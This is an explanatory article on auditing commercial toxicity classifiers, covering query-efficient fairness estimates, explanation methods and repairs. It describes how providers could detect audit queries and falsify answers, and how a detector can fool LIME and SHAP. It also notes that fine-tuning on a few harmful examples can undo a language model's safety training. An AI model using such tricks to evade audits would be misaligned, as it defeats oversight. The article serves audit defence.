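With random sampling, the number of queries grows with 1/ε², where ε is the error the auditor will accept. For an error of 0.02, that is 2,500 queries, ignoring constants. Yan and Zhang assumed that the auditor knows what family of models the company uses, such as linear classifiers. The auditor keeps track of the version space, the set of all models in that family that agree with the answers so far, and picks queries that shrink it until all the remaining models have nearly the same gap. Finding the best possible queries takes too much computation, so Yan and Zhang also designed an approximate method.

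An auditor may want an estimate of the gap in decision rates between two groups to remain correct even if the company later switches to another model that gives the same answers to the auditor's queries. Random sampling does not ensure this. If the auditor has queried half the texts about one group, and the company's models are flexible enough to fit any answers, the company can change every decision on the other half and move the gap by up to 50 points.

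Godinot and colleagues proved that if a company's models can fit any set of answers, no method of choosing queries gives a better guarantee against such a switch than random sampling, because the model's answer to one text doesn't limit its possible answers to others. Their experiments used tabular data rather than text, but the theorem concerns flexible models such as large neural networks.

### How BAFA estimates a gap

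*Audit Me If You Can* (Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues, 2026) adapts the version-space idea to language models with a method called BAFA (Bounded Active Fairness Auditor). BAFA estimates how much a classifier's AUC differs between texts about one group, such as white people, and texts about another, such as Black people.

The auditor starts with a pool of texts and trains surrogate models to imitate the API on the texts queried so far. Hartmann and colleagues used BERT, a fairly small open language model, as the surrogate.

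1. The auditor queries one text for each combination of group and label, such as a harmless comment about Black people.
2. She trains two surrogates that should both score every queried text within 0.01 of the API's score. She trains one to have the largest possible AUC gap on the pool and the other to have the smallest.
3. The two gaps form an interval, and its midpoint is her estimate. If the surrogates have gaps of 0.30 and −0.10, the estimate is 0.10, give or take 0.20.
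4. She runs both surrogates on up to 1,000 texts that she has not yet queried and sends the API the 16 on which they disagree most. A correction keeps the mix of groups and labels close to that of the pool.
5. She retrains both surrogates on all the scores so far and repeats the process.

One surrogate might score the harmless comment "Black drivers get stopped more often on this road" at 0.70 and the other at 0.10. If the API returns 0.65, the second surrogate has to change, and such a small gap may no longer be possible for it. The auditor would probably learn little from a comment that both surrogates score at 0.05.

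The table shows how many queries it took for the average error over 20 runs to fall below 0.02. In stratified sampling, the auditor draws texts at random but keeps the groups in proportion.

| Method | Civil Comments | Biographies |
|---|---|---|
| Stratified sampling | 5,956 | 1,748 |
| Surrogates, with stratified queries | 457 | 512 |
| Surrogates, with queries where they disagree | 144 | 340 |

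On Civil Comments, stratified sampling needed 41 times as many queries as BAFA. Most of the saving came from the surrogates, which cut the number of queries 13-fold without active selection. Choosing queries by disagreement cut it by another factor of three. The 41-fold figure is uncertain because the 95% interval for stratified sampling runs from 1,268 to 7,652 queries. The advantage is smaller if the auditor accepts an error of 0.05. BAFA then needs 80 queries on Civil Comments and 148 on the biographies, compared with 452 and 212 for stratified sampling.

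The first audited model was also a convenient target because it was a HateBERT model, a close relative of the BERT surrogates. The researchers trained it themselves, flipped labels to create a gap of about 0.14, and ran it locally. The biographies are a harder test because the audited model was OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini, which scored how likely each person was to be a professor. After 100 queries, BAFA's average error was 0.098, compared with 0.058 for stratified sampling, though by 250 queries its error was lower. The true gap between men and women was only 0.02 to 0.045, so even an error of 0.02 could leave the auditor unsure whether there was a gap worth reporting.

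BAFA also needs a correct label and a group attribute for every text in the pool, which held about 50,000 texts in each experiment. The datasets used in the experiments already had both. An auditor with new comments from her own forum would have to get them labelled first, and that could easily cost more than she saves on queries.

### Whether the interval is a guarantee

In the experiments that produced these query counts, the researchers already knew the true gap and could see when the error fell below 0.02. A real auditor would have to use the width of the interval to decide when to stop querying, so it matters whether the interval contains the true gap.

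The interval contained the true gap in 95% of rounds on Civil Comments, but in only 33% on the biographies. For a variant of BAFA that chooses queries in a more exploratory way, the figures were 99.9% and 37%. On the biographies, the true gap was on average about 0.01 outside the interval, counting rounds where it was inside as zero. That distance is a quarter to a half of the gap itself. Hartmann and colleagues therefore treat the interval as a practical indicator of uncertainty, not a guarantee, when the surrogate and the audited model differ in design.

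The interval is a guarantee only if some BERT surrogate closely reproduces the API's scores on the whole pool and training finds the surrogates with the largest and smallest gaps. The auditor can't check either condition without querying the rest of the pool. The theorem by Godinot and colleagues is another reason for caution, because BERT is flexible enough that surrogates matching a few hundred scores could probably still differ widely on the other texts. If so, the interval is narrow partly because training tends to find similar surrogates, even though the queries haven't ruled out the others.

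An auditor who wants a guarantee that holds for any classifier can use a worst-case formula from the paper's appendix. For an error of 0.02 with 95% confidence, the formula requires more than 87,000 texts per group, which is more than the whole pool contains.

### Rate limits and cost

BAFA uses more computation to make fewer queries. On Civil Comments, it took about 40 seconds of processing per query on a high-end graphics card. At one API request per second, 5,956 queries take 99 minutes, while BAFA's 144 queries would take about 95 minutes, mostly to train surrogates. BAFA therefore saves little time on a free API with a high rate limit, and an auditor without a suitable graphics card may be better off with random sampling.

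The savings matter more when each query costs money or an audit has to be repeated. Checking eight group gaps at five providers every month for a year would take 2.9 million queries at 5,956 per gap, and 69,000 at 144 per gap. That assumes BAFA works as well on the commercial services as it did on the local model. *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (2026) extends active auditing to several groups at once. Each query contains one example from every group. The auditor does not reconstruct the model, so she is less likely to end up with a copy of it.

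Auditors can also share the work. In *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing*, Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues (2026) divided Civil Comments among 20 simulated auditors and had an open language model classify the comments. When the comments were unevenly divided, many auditors measured a gap with the wrong sign. For example, an auditor with 98 comments about Christians and two about Muslims might base her rate for Muslims on a single flag. Averaging everyone's gaps gives her poor estimate the same weight as the rest. Calculating one gap from the auditors' combined counts avoids this, and they can do it without showing each other the comments.

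But shared counts are easy to fake. In one experiment, the model flagged comments about Muslims 23 percentage points more often than comments about Christians. Two dishonest participants among 22 could make it look fair by inventing harmless comments about Muslims and reporting that the model had not flagged them. Biswas and colleagues had participants report in small rounds and gave less weight to those whose new reports didn't fit their earlier ones. With this defence, clearly unfair models never passed as fair, even when 49% of the participants were dishonest. The defence was tested only against dishonest participants who acted separately.

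### Providers that recognise the auditor

So far the API has given the auditor the same answers as everyone else. A provider that recognises her queries could give her different ones. Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, calculated how little it would have to change. Suppose a provider passes the audit if the difference in flag rates is at most ε, and its real difference is d. It must change at least

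(|d| − ε) × n_min

answers, rounded up, where n_min is the number of queries about the smaller group. With 200 queries for each of two groups, a provider that is one percentage point over the limit has to change only two answers out of 400.

According to Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues (2025), in *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge*, the auditor can't spot the changes by comparing the answers with labelled data if the provider knows which data she will use. She has to accept any set of answers reasonably close to her labels, since honest classifiers also make mistakes. Some of those sets also treat the groups equally; otherwise, she could have called the provider unfair without an audit. A provider that knows the labels can find and return such a set, and will then look both fair and honest.

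Keeping the auditor's labels private makes manipulation harder, because the provider doesn't know which changed answers will look suspicious. The auditor still has to decide how many disagreements between the answers and her labels to tolerate. If the limit is too strict, she could accuse an honest provider, but loosening it leaves more room for manipulation. The limit should probably be fairly loose for hate speech, since the labels are often wrong or disputed.

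The auditor can also check for changed answers by including queries whose real answers she already knows, for instance because she sent the same texts earlier from an ordinary account. Godinot and colleagues call these canaries. If the provider changes m of n answers, and each of k canaries has a probability q of going unrecognised, the chance of catching the provider is 1 − (1 − qm/n)^k. With two changes in 400 answers, five canaries and q = 0.8, that chance is 2%.

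Their own protocol hides the audit inside a larger set of texts. The provider first commits to an answer for every text in the set. The auditor then retrieves some of the answers using a cryptographic method that conceals which ones she has read. To pass reliably, the provider has to falsify answers across the whole set, which makes the canaries more likely to reveal the falsification.

The researchers calculated the effect for a hate-speech classifier they had trained on HateDay tweets. Its flag rates differed by 0.8 points between language groups. Hiding half of that difference took 7 false answers in an ordinary audit and 26 under the protocol. Even with 50 canaries, however, the chance of detection rose only from 1.5% to 2.8%. The protocol worked much better on a criminal reoffending dataset with a 16-point difference between racial groups, where the chance of detection rose from 68%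 to 90%. It is therefore most useful when the gap is large, and least useful when the gap is small and one group is rare.

These papers analyse what a provider could do, but they do not show that any provider of a moderation API has done it. Godinot and colleagues cite a 2025 Reuters report of a similar case, in which Meta tracked the search terms that Japanese regulators used to look for scam ads in its public ad library, ran the same searches itself, and deleted the ads that came up.

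Unlike a regulator who must announce an audit, an external auditor of a commercial API can sign up as an ordinary customer. The provider can easily recognise the published HateCheck sentences if she sends them, but it would have much more trouble recognising new sentences of the same kind sent among ordinary comments.

### Searching for the worst case

A random sample shows how a classifier handles ordinary text. It will rarely contain the wording that a determined user finds after an hour of trying to get an insult past the filter. The auditor has to search for such wording deliberately, and access to the weights helps a great deal with that search.

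With black-box access, an auditor learns by trial and error, because each query returns the score for one text and doesn't show what to change next. With white-box access, she can also use gradients to see which changes would move the score most. A comment of 20 tokens enters a BERT-sized network as 15,360 numbers, 768 for each token. One backward pass shows how the score responds to a small change in each number, and takes about as much computation as a few ordinary runs. Measuring the responses one by one would take more than 15,000 runs, and an API that accepts only text would not allow it.

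Gradients describe the effect of very small changes, so they can only guide an auditor who is replacing whole words. She still has to run the classifier on each promising text to see whether it fails, but she has a shortlist to check, whereas a black-box auditor might have to try thousands of variants. Casper and colleagues argue that white-box searches are therefore more efficient and more reliable at finding rare failures, and that a model that withstands them deserves more confidence than one that has withstood only black-box searches.

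A black-box search has the advantage of testing the whole service, including any filters the provider has placed around the model. It also shows what ordinary users could find for themselves, since they have the same access. With either kind of access, the auditor cannot estimate the error rate on a real forum from the share of failures among the texts she finds, because she went looking for failures. If she finds no failures, a better search might still find some.

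## Finding out why a classifier errs

An auditor who finds a wrongly flagged comment still does not know why the classifier flagged it. In the invented example above, the harmless comment "I'm a gay man and I take the number 9 bus" scored 0.64. Asking why can mean three things, and the access she needs depends on which one she means.

| Question | A possible answer | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
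| Which words moved the score? | "Gay" raised it by 0.44 compared with "tall" | Black-box, if the API returns scores |
| What does the model compute from the text? | An internal feature responds to any mention of gay people and pushes the score up | White-box or de facto white-box; grey-box if the activations are enough |
| What in training produced that computation? | Most training comments containing "gay" were insults | Outside-the-box |

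Answering one of these questions does not answer the others. "Gay" might raise the score because annotators objected to any mention of homosexuality, or because nearly every comment they saw containing the word was abusive. The auditor would measure the same 0.44 in both cases.

### Dividing a score among the words

A swap tests one word at a time. To divide a text's score among all its words, auditors often use Shapley values. These come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. SHAP is a widely used method for estimating Shapley values.

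Suppose a classifier gives the harmless comment "Damn good gay bar" a score of 0.65. The auditor hides some of the words behind a placeholder, sends the result to the API, and repeats this for every combination. Four words that are each visible or hidden make 16 versions. In this invented example "bar" never changes the score, so eight scores describe all 16:

| Visible words, with or without "bar" | Score |
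|---|---|
| none | 0.05 |
| damn | 0.25 |
| good | 0.05 |
| gay | 0.35 |
| damn, good | 0.15 |
| damn, gay | 0.85 |
| good, gay | 0.25 |
| damn, good, gay | 0.65 |

The fully hidden text scores 0.05, so the words have 0.60 to share. The auditor now reveals them one at a time and notes how much each one changes the score. The order matters: "gay" adds 0.30 if it comes first but 0.60 if it comes straight after "damn", because this classifier reacts strongly to a swear word near the name of a group. She therefore averages over all possible orders. Without "bar", there are six:

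| Order | damn | good | gay |
|---|---|---|---|
| damn, good, gay | +0.20 | −0.10 | +0.50 |
| damn, gay, good | +0.20 | −0.20 | +0.60 |
| good, damn, gay | +0.10 | 0.00 | +0.50 |
| good, gay, damn | +0.40 | 0.00 | +0.20 |
| gay, damn, good | +0.50 | −0.20 | +0.30 |
| gay, good, damn | +0.40 | −0.10 | +0.30 |
| **Average** | **+0.30** | **−0.10** | **+0.40** |

The averages are the Shapley values. They add up to 0.60, with nothing for "bar". In general, the value of word i in a text of n words is

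φ_i = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S and i) − v(S)].

The sum runs over every set S of words that excludes i, |S| is the number of words in S, and v(S) is the score when only those words are visible. The fraction is the share of orderings of the words in which exactly the words in S come before i.

Each additional word doubles the number of versions. A 20-word comment has about a million, and a comment of 48 words, the average length in Civil Comments, has 281 trillion. SHAP software therefore scores a sample of versions and estimates the values from those.

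### Which words drive the commercial APIs

Hartmann and colleagues applied SHAP to all five services in their 2024 audit. To save queries, they used only the texts from HateXplain and ToxiGen that a service had misclassified. They still needed more than a million queries. Perspective, which allowed one query per second, and Microsoft's service each took two weeks of continuous requests.

The auditors averaged the values of similar words, such as "woman" and "women", and listed the words that contributed most to each service's errors. Names of groups were prominent among the words that contributed to false positives. For OpenAI on ToxiGen, the top five words were "gay", "kill", "chinese", "muslim" and "christians". For Google, 26 of the top 50 were identity terms. Hateful texts that the services missed often contained pleasant words such as "lucky", "brave" and "health".

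Two auditors reread about 2,000 of the errors with the word values highlighted and recorded a likely reason for each. The table gives some of the reasons for false positives, as a percentage of all those recorded for each service.

| Reason | Amazon | OpenAI | Google | Microsoft | Perspective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral sentence naming a group | 20 | 15 | 18 | 27 | 6 |
| Descriptive statement | 16 | 12 | 35 | 9 | 16 |
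| Slur in a text that is not hateful | 16 | 13 | 5 | 16 | 23 |
| Reply that opposes hate | 9 | 6 | 9 | 7 | 9 |
| Dialect | 7 | 7 | 1 | 6 | 5 |

Implicit hate accounted for 19% to 28% of the reasons for missed texts, and unfamiliar or disguised names for a group accounted for 8% to 15%.

These results are less direct than they look. The 2,000 errors were a 5% sample, which implies around 40,000 errors and perhaps a few dozen queries for each, so the individual word values are probably rough. The auditors also used those values to decide why each text was misclassified, so if SHAP wrongly highlighted "gay" in a sentence, they might have blamed the identity term for the error. Because they did not analyse correctly classified texts, the lists cannot show whether "gay" matters more in errors than elsewhere. However, the main finding is supported by a test that does not use Shapley values: swapping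 identity terms also showed that "gay" raised scores at every service.

### Convincing explanations that are wrong

*SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification* (2026) uses an existing distinction between plausible explanations, which look reasonable to a reader, and faithful ones, which reflect how the model reached its result. An explanation that highlights the word "gay" is plausible because readers already suspect that word, but this is not evidence that the explanation is faithful.

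Even exact Shapley values can mislead. Suppose a classifier scores the sarcastic comment "Lovely vermin" at 0.80, "vermin" alone at 0.50, "lovely" alone at 0.10, and the text with both words hidden at 0.40. Adding "lovely" lowers the score by 0.30 when "vermin" is hidden and raises it by 0.30 when "vermin" is visible. Its Shapley value is the average of these two effects, which is zero. Yet removing "lovely" from the comment would cut the score from 0.80 to 0.50, enough to change the decision at a threshold of 0.7.

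*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a general result of this kind. It covers every method whose values add up to the difference between the score and a baseline, and which treats each input separately when the model does. SHAP meets both conditions. For flexible models such as neural networks, infinitely many pairs of models have identical values but behave differently when the input changes. Someone who sees only the values therefore cannot be sure of predicting the effect of a change better than by random guessing. The proof assumes inputs that can take many values, whereas a word in the example above is only visible or hidden. The paper's experiments used tables and images. The "Lovely vermin" example shows that the same problem can arise with hidden words.

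Bilodeau and colleagues recommend choosing a specific question and then querying the model repeatedly to answer it. An auditor who wants to know whether the word "gay" caused the classifier to flag a text can replace it with ten ordinary words and compare the scores, which takes far fewer queries than computing a full set of Shapley values.

A dishonest provider could also manipulate the explanation. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, built a classifier that predicted reoffending from race alone, using records of 6,172 defendants in Florida. LIME changes an input many times and fits a simple formula to the resulting scores. Like SHAP, it relies on artificial inputs, which tend to look different from real ones. The researchers trained a detector to tell the two apart. Real records went to the racist classifier, and artificial ones went to a harmless classifier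 that used an irrelevant feature.

LIME then ranked the irrelevant feature first for every defendant in the test set. The trick worked less well on SHAP, removing race from first place for 84% of defendants when there was one irrelevant feature and 67% when there were two. The version designed to fool SHAP also agreed with the original racist classifier on only 91% of real records, because the detector sometimes mistook real records for artificial ones.

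The experiment did not involve text, but the trick might be easier with text. In 2024, the auditors replaced words with BERT's mask token, a string that almost never occurs in a real comment. A provider could simply search for it. Even without the trick, a classifier might react oddly to this string, so replacing words with other ordinary words is probably safer.

Chauhan, Duguet and colleagues (2025), in *SHLIME*, repeated the reoffending experiment and found that some combinations of LIME and SHAP detected the hidden bias substantially better. Explanations from the provider itself need even more caution. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) reviews work on "fairwashing", in which a company explains an unfair model using a second model that gives similar answers for respectable-looking reasons. According to the review, this remains possible even when the public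 can see all the unfair model's predictions, if the auditor relies on explanations instead of inspecting the model.

### Looking inside the model

With the weights, an auditor can use gradients instead of hiding words. Removing a word is too large a change for a plain gradient, so a method called Integrated Gradients moves in small steps from the numbers b for a blank input to the numbers x for the real text. The value of the j-th number is

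(x_j − b_j) × (average gradient for j along the way).

The auditor then adds up the values for each word. These values also sum to a fixed total, so the theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues applies to Integrated Gradients too. They found that the plain gradient is often more reliable for questions about very small changes. Access to the weights therefore does not by itself make this type of explanation trustworthy.

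A probe is a small classifier that an auditor trains on the model's activations to find out what information they contain. For example, she could collect tweets in two dialects and train a probe to tell them apart. If it succeeds, the activations contain information about dialect, but the model may not use that information to compute the toxicity score. A failure can be more informative. Casper and colleagues point out that if no classifier can recover a piece of information from the model's internal representations, this is stronger evidence that the model will not act on it than any set of example outputs. A failure to recover dialect would suggest that the toxicity score does not depend on it, but the auditor would still have to rule out that her probe was too simple.

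Probes find only what the auditor thought of looking for. Sparse autoencoders are meant to produce a list of candidates without her having to name them first. At one point in the model, a sparse autoencoder takes the activations x, perhaps 768 numbers, and converts them into a much longer list of features:

h = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

Training adjusts the matrix W_enc and the offsets b_enc so that a second matrix can reconstruct x from h with only a few features active for each word. The function σ sets most features to zero. Ideally, each feature then corresponds to something a person can recognise, such as insults or mentions of religion.

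*Qwen-Scope* (2026) describes a toxicity detector built from such features. Its developers selected features that were active much more often on toxic examples than on clean ones, and flagged new texts when those features became active. They can trace every flag to a feature, a layer of the model and a position in the text. This makes the detector easy to inspect, but does not guarantee that a selected feature represents toxicity. If the toxic examples mention gay people more often than the clean ones do, a feature for gay people could also be selected.

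Research on toxic output from language models ran into a similar problem. *Breaking Bad Tokens* (2025) ran a list of profane and derogatory terms through sparse autoencoders and selected the features that activated most strongly or most often. Some were unrelated to toxicity, and the researchers had to discard them by hand, using automatically generated descriptions of what each feature responds to. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) found that probes built on sparse autoencoder features had no consistent advantage over simpler probes on the raw activations.

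It is also hard to isolate a single cause inside a model. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) tested a method that erases the directions in a model's activations associated with particular shortcuts. The method lowered the accuracy of a BERT trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another by about 15 percentage points, so those directions evidently also carried information needed for the task.

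### From the training data to the model

An auditor who completely understood the network would still need its training data to find out where its behavior came from. But a pattern in the data is not proof that the model learned it.

Ravuru and Srivastava tested this on MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs that agree, contradict each other or do neither. They found ten surface patterns associated with particular labels, such as the word "never" in contradictions, and had a language model rewrite examples to remove a pattern without changing the correct answer. A classifier had relied on a pattern if removing it lowered the classifier's probability for the associated label. BERT relied on nine of the ten patterns and RoBERTa, a similar model with stronger pretraining, relied on six, although both had learned from the same data. There was one pattern that neither model relied on, even though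 the odds of its label were ten times higher when the pattern was present.

The two models behaved more alike on Civil Comments, where both relied on all ten patterns found. Six of those patterns involved identity terms. Some rewrites removed several patterns at once, so the effect of any single pattern may be smaller than measured. In a check of 100 rewrites on the sentence-pair task, six had changed the correct answer.

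The rewriting test needs only the classifier's scores. An auditor with the training data and ordinary API access could therefore find suspicious patterns and test them without seeing the weights.

### Perspective and African-American English

African-American English comprises varieties of English spoken mostly by African Americans. *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020) found that Perspective's toxicity scores rose with the likelihood that a text was in this dialect. The correlations were weak, at 0.16 for the openings of texts and 0.21 for their continuations, and the dialect texts might actually have been ruder. *A Comprehensive View of the Biases of Toxicity and Sentiment Analysis Methods* (2024) controlled for grammar, types of words and meaning. It still found bias against expressions from the dialect in most of the six tools it tested, which included Perspective and three sentiment tools.

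Outsiders could measure the disparity, but in their review of the Perspective literature, Hartmann and colleagues call it "measurable but not explicable". Jigsaw released part of its annotation scheme but did not document who the annotators were, where the texts came from or how the labelling worked. At least three explanations fit the scores.

The annotators' own views may have made the dialect seem offensive to them. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) asked 641 people in the United States to rate 15 posts. White and Black participants did not differ significantly in how offensive they found the posts in African-American English. In a second study, with 571 posts and 173 participants, conservatives and people with traditional values rated such posts as more offensive. So a record of each annotator's race would not have been enough to test this explanation.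 *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* likewise found that no single demographic trait or experience determines how people judge toxic content.

The guidelines may also have been at fault, since the same people can produce different labels under different instructions. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) found that annotators were significantly less likely to call a tweet offensive when they were told that it was in African-American English.

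Or the problem may be how the texts were selected. If most comments in the dialect came from heated arguments, a model could learn to associate the dialect with toxicity even if every label were correct. Badly skewed selection can go unnoticed. In their 2024 audit, Hartmann and colleagues cite a well-known hate-speech dataset in which one author wrote 90% of the racist tweets.

In 2021, Sap and colleagues also tried to work backwards from Perspective's scores to its annotators. On posts in African-American English, the scores correlated slightly more with white participants' ratings of how racist the posts were than with Black participants' ratings. The difference was only 0.08 and not quite statistically significant, and the researchers describe this part of the study as a pilot. Even a clear match would not identify the annotators, because skewed texts or poor guidelines could lead to the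 same scores.

Jigsaw was more open than most providers. Its *Supporting Online Conversations at Scale with AI* says the company publicly shared evaluations, training data and benchmarks. VentureBeat's *Jigsaw's AI-powered toxic language detector is now processing 500 million requests daily* reports that one public dataset includes individual labels from almost 9,000 raters. Researchers can use it to study how those raters disagreed. But Perspective was trained on 38 million records, and outsiders cannot tell how well the public dataset represents them.

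With the full records, an auditor could compare the labels that different annotators gave to the same comments in African-American English. She could also check whether those labels changed when Jigsaw revised its instructions, and count how many comments from each source were labelled toxic. To confirm a cause, someone would have to train two models that differ only in the suspected factor. Jigsaw has done this for annotators by comparing models trained on labels from different groups of raters, in work listed on the Perspective API website. Hartmann and colleagues have asked Jigsaw to release its annotation guidelines and the model versions for each language when the service closes.

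## Evaluating a classifier and improving it

If Jigsaw released its annotation records, an auditor might learn why Perspective gave higher scores to comments in African-American English, but the release would not change the scores. Someone with access to the model would have to change it, and someone would then have to check that the change had worked.

An evaluation is a finding about how a classifier behaves, such as "it flags 30% of harmless comments that mention gay people". An improvement is a change that lowers the error rate on texts other than those used to find the fault. Testing on other texts matters because a provider can remove the reported errors without improving the classifier. If an auditor reports 50 wrongly flagged comments and the provider adds those exact comments to a list of exceptions, all 50 will pass, but the classifier will still flag 30% of new harmless comments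 that mention gay people.

An auditor can test whether a provider has improved its classifier or only patched the examples she reported. She can collect 100 wrongly flagged comments, report 50 and keep the rest to herself. If all the reported comments pass after the next update but only five of the others do, the provider has probably patched only the ones she reported.

### Two classifiers with the same fault

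Imagine two toxicity classifiers, A and B, that return identical scores for all 5,000 texts an auditor sends. Both flag 30% of the harmless comments that mention gay people, but they learned to do so from different data:

- A's training data included 2,000 harmless comments containing "gay". Annotators labelled 1,200 of them toxic because the guidelines told them to treat any mention of sexuality as offensive.
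- B's training data included only 40 comments containing "gay". Annotators labelled all of them correctly, but 36 really were abusive.

The auditor's verdict is the same for both, but the repairs differ. A's provider has to rewrite the guidelines and relabel the comments, because labelling more comments under the old guidelines would produce more wrong labels. B's provider needs more harmless comments that contain the word, and relabelling the 40 it has would change nothing.

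As with African-American English, the auditor cannot identify the cause from the scores alone. She could probably find it in an hour by reading the guidelines and a sample of the labels.

A provider can sometimes repair a classifier without knowing the cause of the fault, but knowing it makes the repair easier and more reliable. Several thousand new harmless comments with correct labels would probably help both classifiers, though in classifier A they would have to outweigh 1,200 wrong labels.

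### Whether auditors should help with repairs

Casper and colleagues count the lack of help with repairs among the main limitations of black-box audits. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A black-box audit shows that a model fails on certain inputs, but offers little insight into how to address the failure.
2. The main repair it makes possible is therefore to train the model on the failing inputs.
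3. Such training can leave the underlying problem in place, may need many examples, and may introduce new problems.
4. A repair that does not reach the root of a problem is not robust.
5. White-box and outside-the-box methods reveal more about the nature of a flaw, so they allow more precise repairs.

They conclude that audits should come with deeper access when more scrutiny is needed.

Cathy O'Neil, who runs an algorithmic auditing company, replied in *Black box auditing is fine* (2024), a post on her blog mathbabe. She accepts that black-box audits give limited help with repairs but denies that this is a flaw. In her view, an auditor decides whether something is going wrong, such as a system treating Black patients badly, and the people who fix the problem find out exactly what went wrong. An auditor who also sold repairs would have a conflict of interest, because she could earn more by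 finding problems or by reporting only the ones she knew how to fix.

Someone who is paid for the repair does have a conflict of interest. That doesn't apply to an auditor who reads the guidelines, tells the provider that the guidelines caused the fault, and then leaves, so O'Neil's objection is not a reason to deny auditors deeper access.

Her division of labour works well when the provider wants to fix the problem. Jigsaw already had Perspective's weights, data and guidelines, so a good list of failures could have been enough for its engineers to start work. This division works less well if the provider does not want to look for the cause, or if outsiders need to know whether a repair fixed more than the reported failures.

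The evidence for the fourth premise also fits toxicity classifiers poorly. Casper and colleagues cite cases in which people almost entirely undid a language model's safety training by fine-tuning it on a few harmful examples. Users of a moderation API cannot normally fine-tune the built-in model, so they could not undo a repair this way, but they could still find a new wording that the repair does not cover.

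O'Neil disagrees more deeply with Casper and colleagues about whether a system's reasoning matters to an audit. Casper and colleagues warn that a system can pass statistical tests for discrimination while its underlying reasoning remains biased. O'Neil answers that an auditor need not care about the reasoning as long as the system *consistently* passes a good set of tests. For a toxicity classifier, whether such tests are enough depends on whether they cover the comments it will receive in the future. A classifier that has merely memorised the right score for "I'm a gay man and I take the number 9 bus" may fail when "bus" is changed to "tram".

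### Real decisions and test queries

Casper and colleagues also say that black-box auditors have to guess which inputs are relevant. O'Neil rejects this because her audits use all the historical data she can get, so she sees how a system treated actual people. Some companies hand over the data voluntarily, and others do so because a regulator insists.

This is more access than an outsider with an API key has, since she can only send texts she has written or collected and does not know how the classifier handled other people's comments. Records of past decisions are information about deployment, so in the terms used here O'Neil has some outside-the-box access even when she never sees the weights. The two sides partly mean different things by "black-box".

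Real decisions avoid several problems with test queries. They cover the actual mix of comments and reflect the deployer's threshold and its moderators' choices. The provider also made them before it knew about the audit, so it could not have given the auditor special treatment at the time.

Suppose a site receives 1,000 comments and holds 20 for its moderators, who reject 15. An auditor can calculate a precision of 75% if she trusts the moderators' decisions. Nobody reviewed the other 980 comments, so she has to get a sample of them labelled before she can estimate recall.

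The records may also be incomplete. *Why Better Platform Data Won't Show Regulators What They Need to See* (Stravato Emes, 2026) cites studies which found that research APIs left out about half of the content Instagram showed users in its Explore feed. An auditor who relies on a company's own records should compare a sample of them with what users actually saw.

### Training on the reported examples

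The third premise is easier to test. In *Checking HateCheck*, Luz de Araujo and Roth (2022) examined what happens when developers train a classifier on the sentences used in an audit. They further trained BERT models, which had already learned to detect hate speech from one of two collections of tweets, on half of the HateCheck sentences available for training. In some runs they left out every sentence about one group, every sentence from one test, or a family of related tests, such as those involving negation.

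| Texts used to check the result | Effect of the extra training |
|---|---|
| New sentences from tests seen in training | Large improvement |
| Sentences about a group left out of training | Improvement |
| A test left out of training, with related tests included | Smaller improvement |
| A whole family of tests left out of training | No improvement |
| Ordinary tweets | Significantly worse |

Training on reported examples can therefore also fix errors on similar sentences. A provider that trains on "No immigrant deserves to die" will probably also correct its classifier's error on the same sentence about Muslims, because HateCheck uses the same template for each group. It should not expect to fix a different kind of error, such as flagging slurs that group members have reclaimed.

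The extra training could seriously damage performance on ordinary tweets. For a tweet that used an anti-gay slur as an insult, the probability one model gave to the correct label, "hateful", fell from 98% to 0.2%. This was one of the most extreme changes that Luz de Araujo and Roth found. They trained on the tweets first and the test sentences second, which can make a model forget some of what it learned earlier. A provider that mixed the new examples into its full training set would probably do less damage.

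*Specification Overfitting in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reports that HateCheck's developers suggested adding training examples similar to the tests a model had failed, but warned that these might introduce other biases. An auditor checking a repair should therefore test the classifier on the reported examples, new examples of the same fault, and a random sample of ordinary comments.

### When publication leads to a repair

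The best-known evidence that an outside audit can change a commercial API comes from face analysis. In May 2017, the Gender Shades study tested how well services from IBM, Microsoft and Face++ recognised the gender of members of parliament in photographs, comparing results for women and men with darker and lighter skin. The auditors sent the companies the results in December 2017, in a paper that did not name them, and published the names in February 2018.

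Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, repeated the test in August 2018 and added two companies, Amazon and Kairos. Nobody had given the companies the test photographs between the two audits. The table shows error rates in per cent and the gap, in percentage points, between the groups with the highest and lowest rates.

| Company | Error, 2017 | Error, 2018 | Gap, 2017 | Gap, 2018 |
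|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 12.1 | 4.4 | 34.4 | 16.7 |
| Microsoft | 6.2 | 0.5 | 20.8 | 1.5 |
| Face++ | 9.9 | 1.6 | 33.7 | 3.6 |
| Amazon | – | 8.7 | – | 31.4 |
| Kairos | – | 6.6 | – | 22.5 |

All three audited companies released new versions, IBM after 66 days and the other two after about 190. Darker-skinned women had the highest error rates in the first audit, and their error rates fell the most, by 18 to 30 percentage points. With only black-box access, the auditors showed which group the services failed on, and the companies worked out how to reduce the errors themselves, apparently by adding more varied training data. O'Neil thinks the work should be divided this way.

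Nobody had tested Amazon and Kairos in 2017, which weakens the comparison with them, because they may have improved just as quickly from a worse start. Raji and Buolamwini suggest that naming several competitors at once put pressure on each of them, but the study cannot show whether companies updated their products because of that pressure or for other reasons.

The companies' own figures also needed checking. IBM reported an error rate of 3.5% for darker-skinned women on its own version of the test, while Raji and Buolamwini measured 17%. IBM had counted only the answers in which its system was at least 99% confident.

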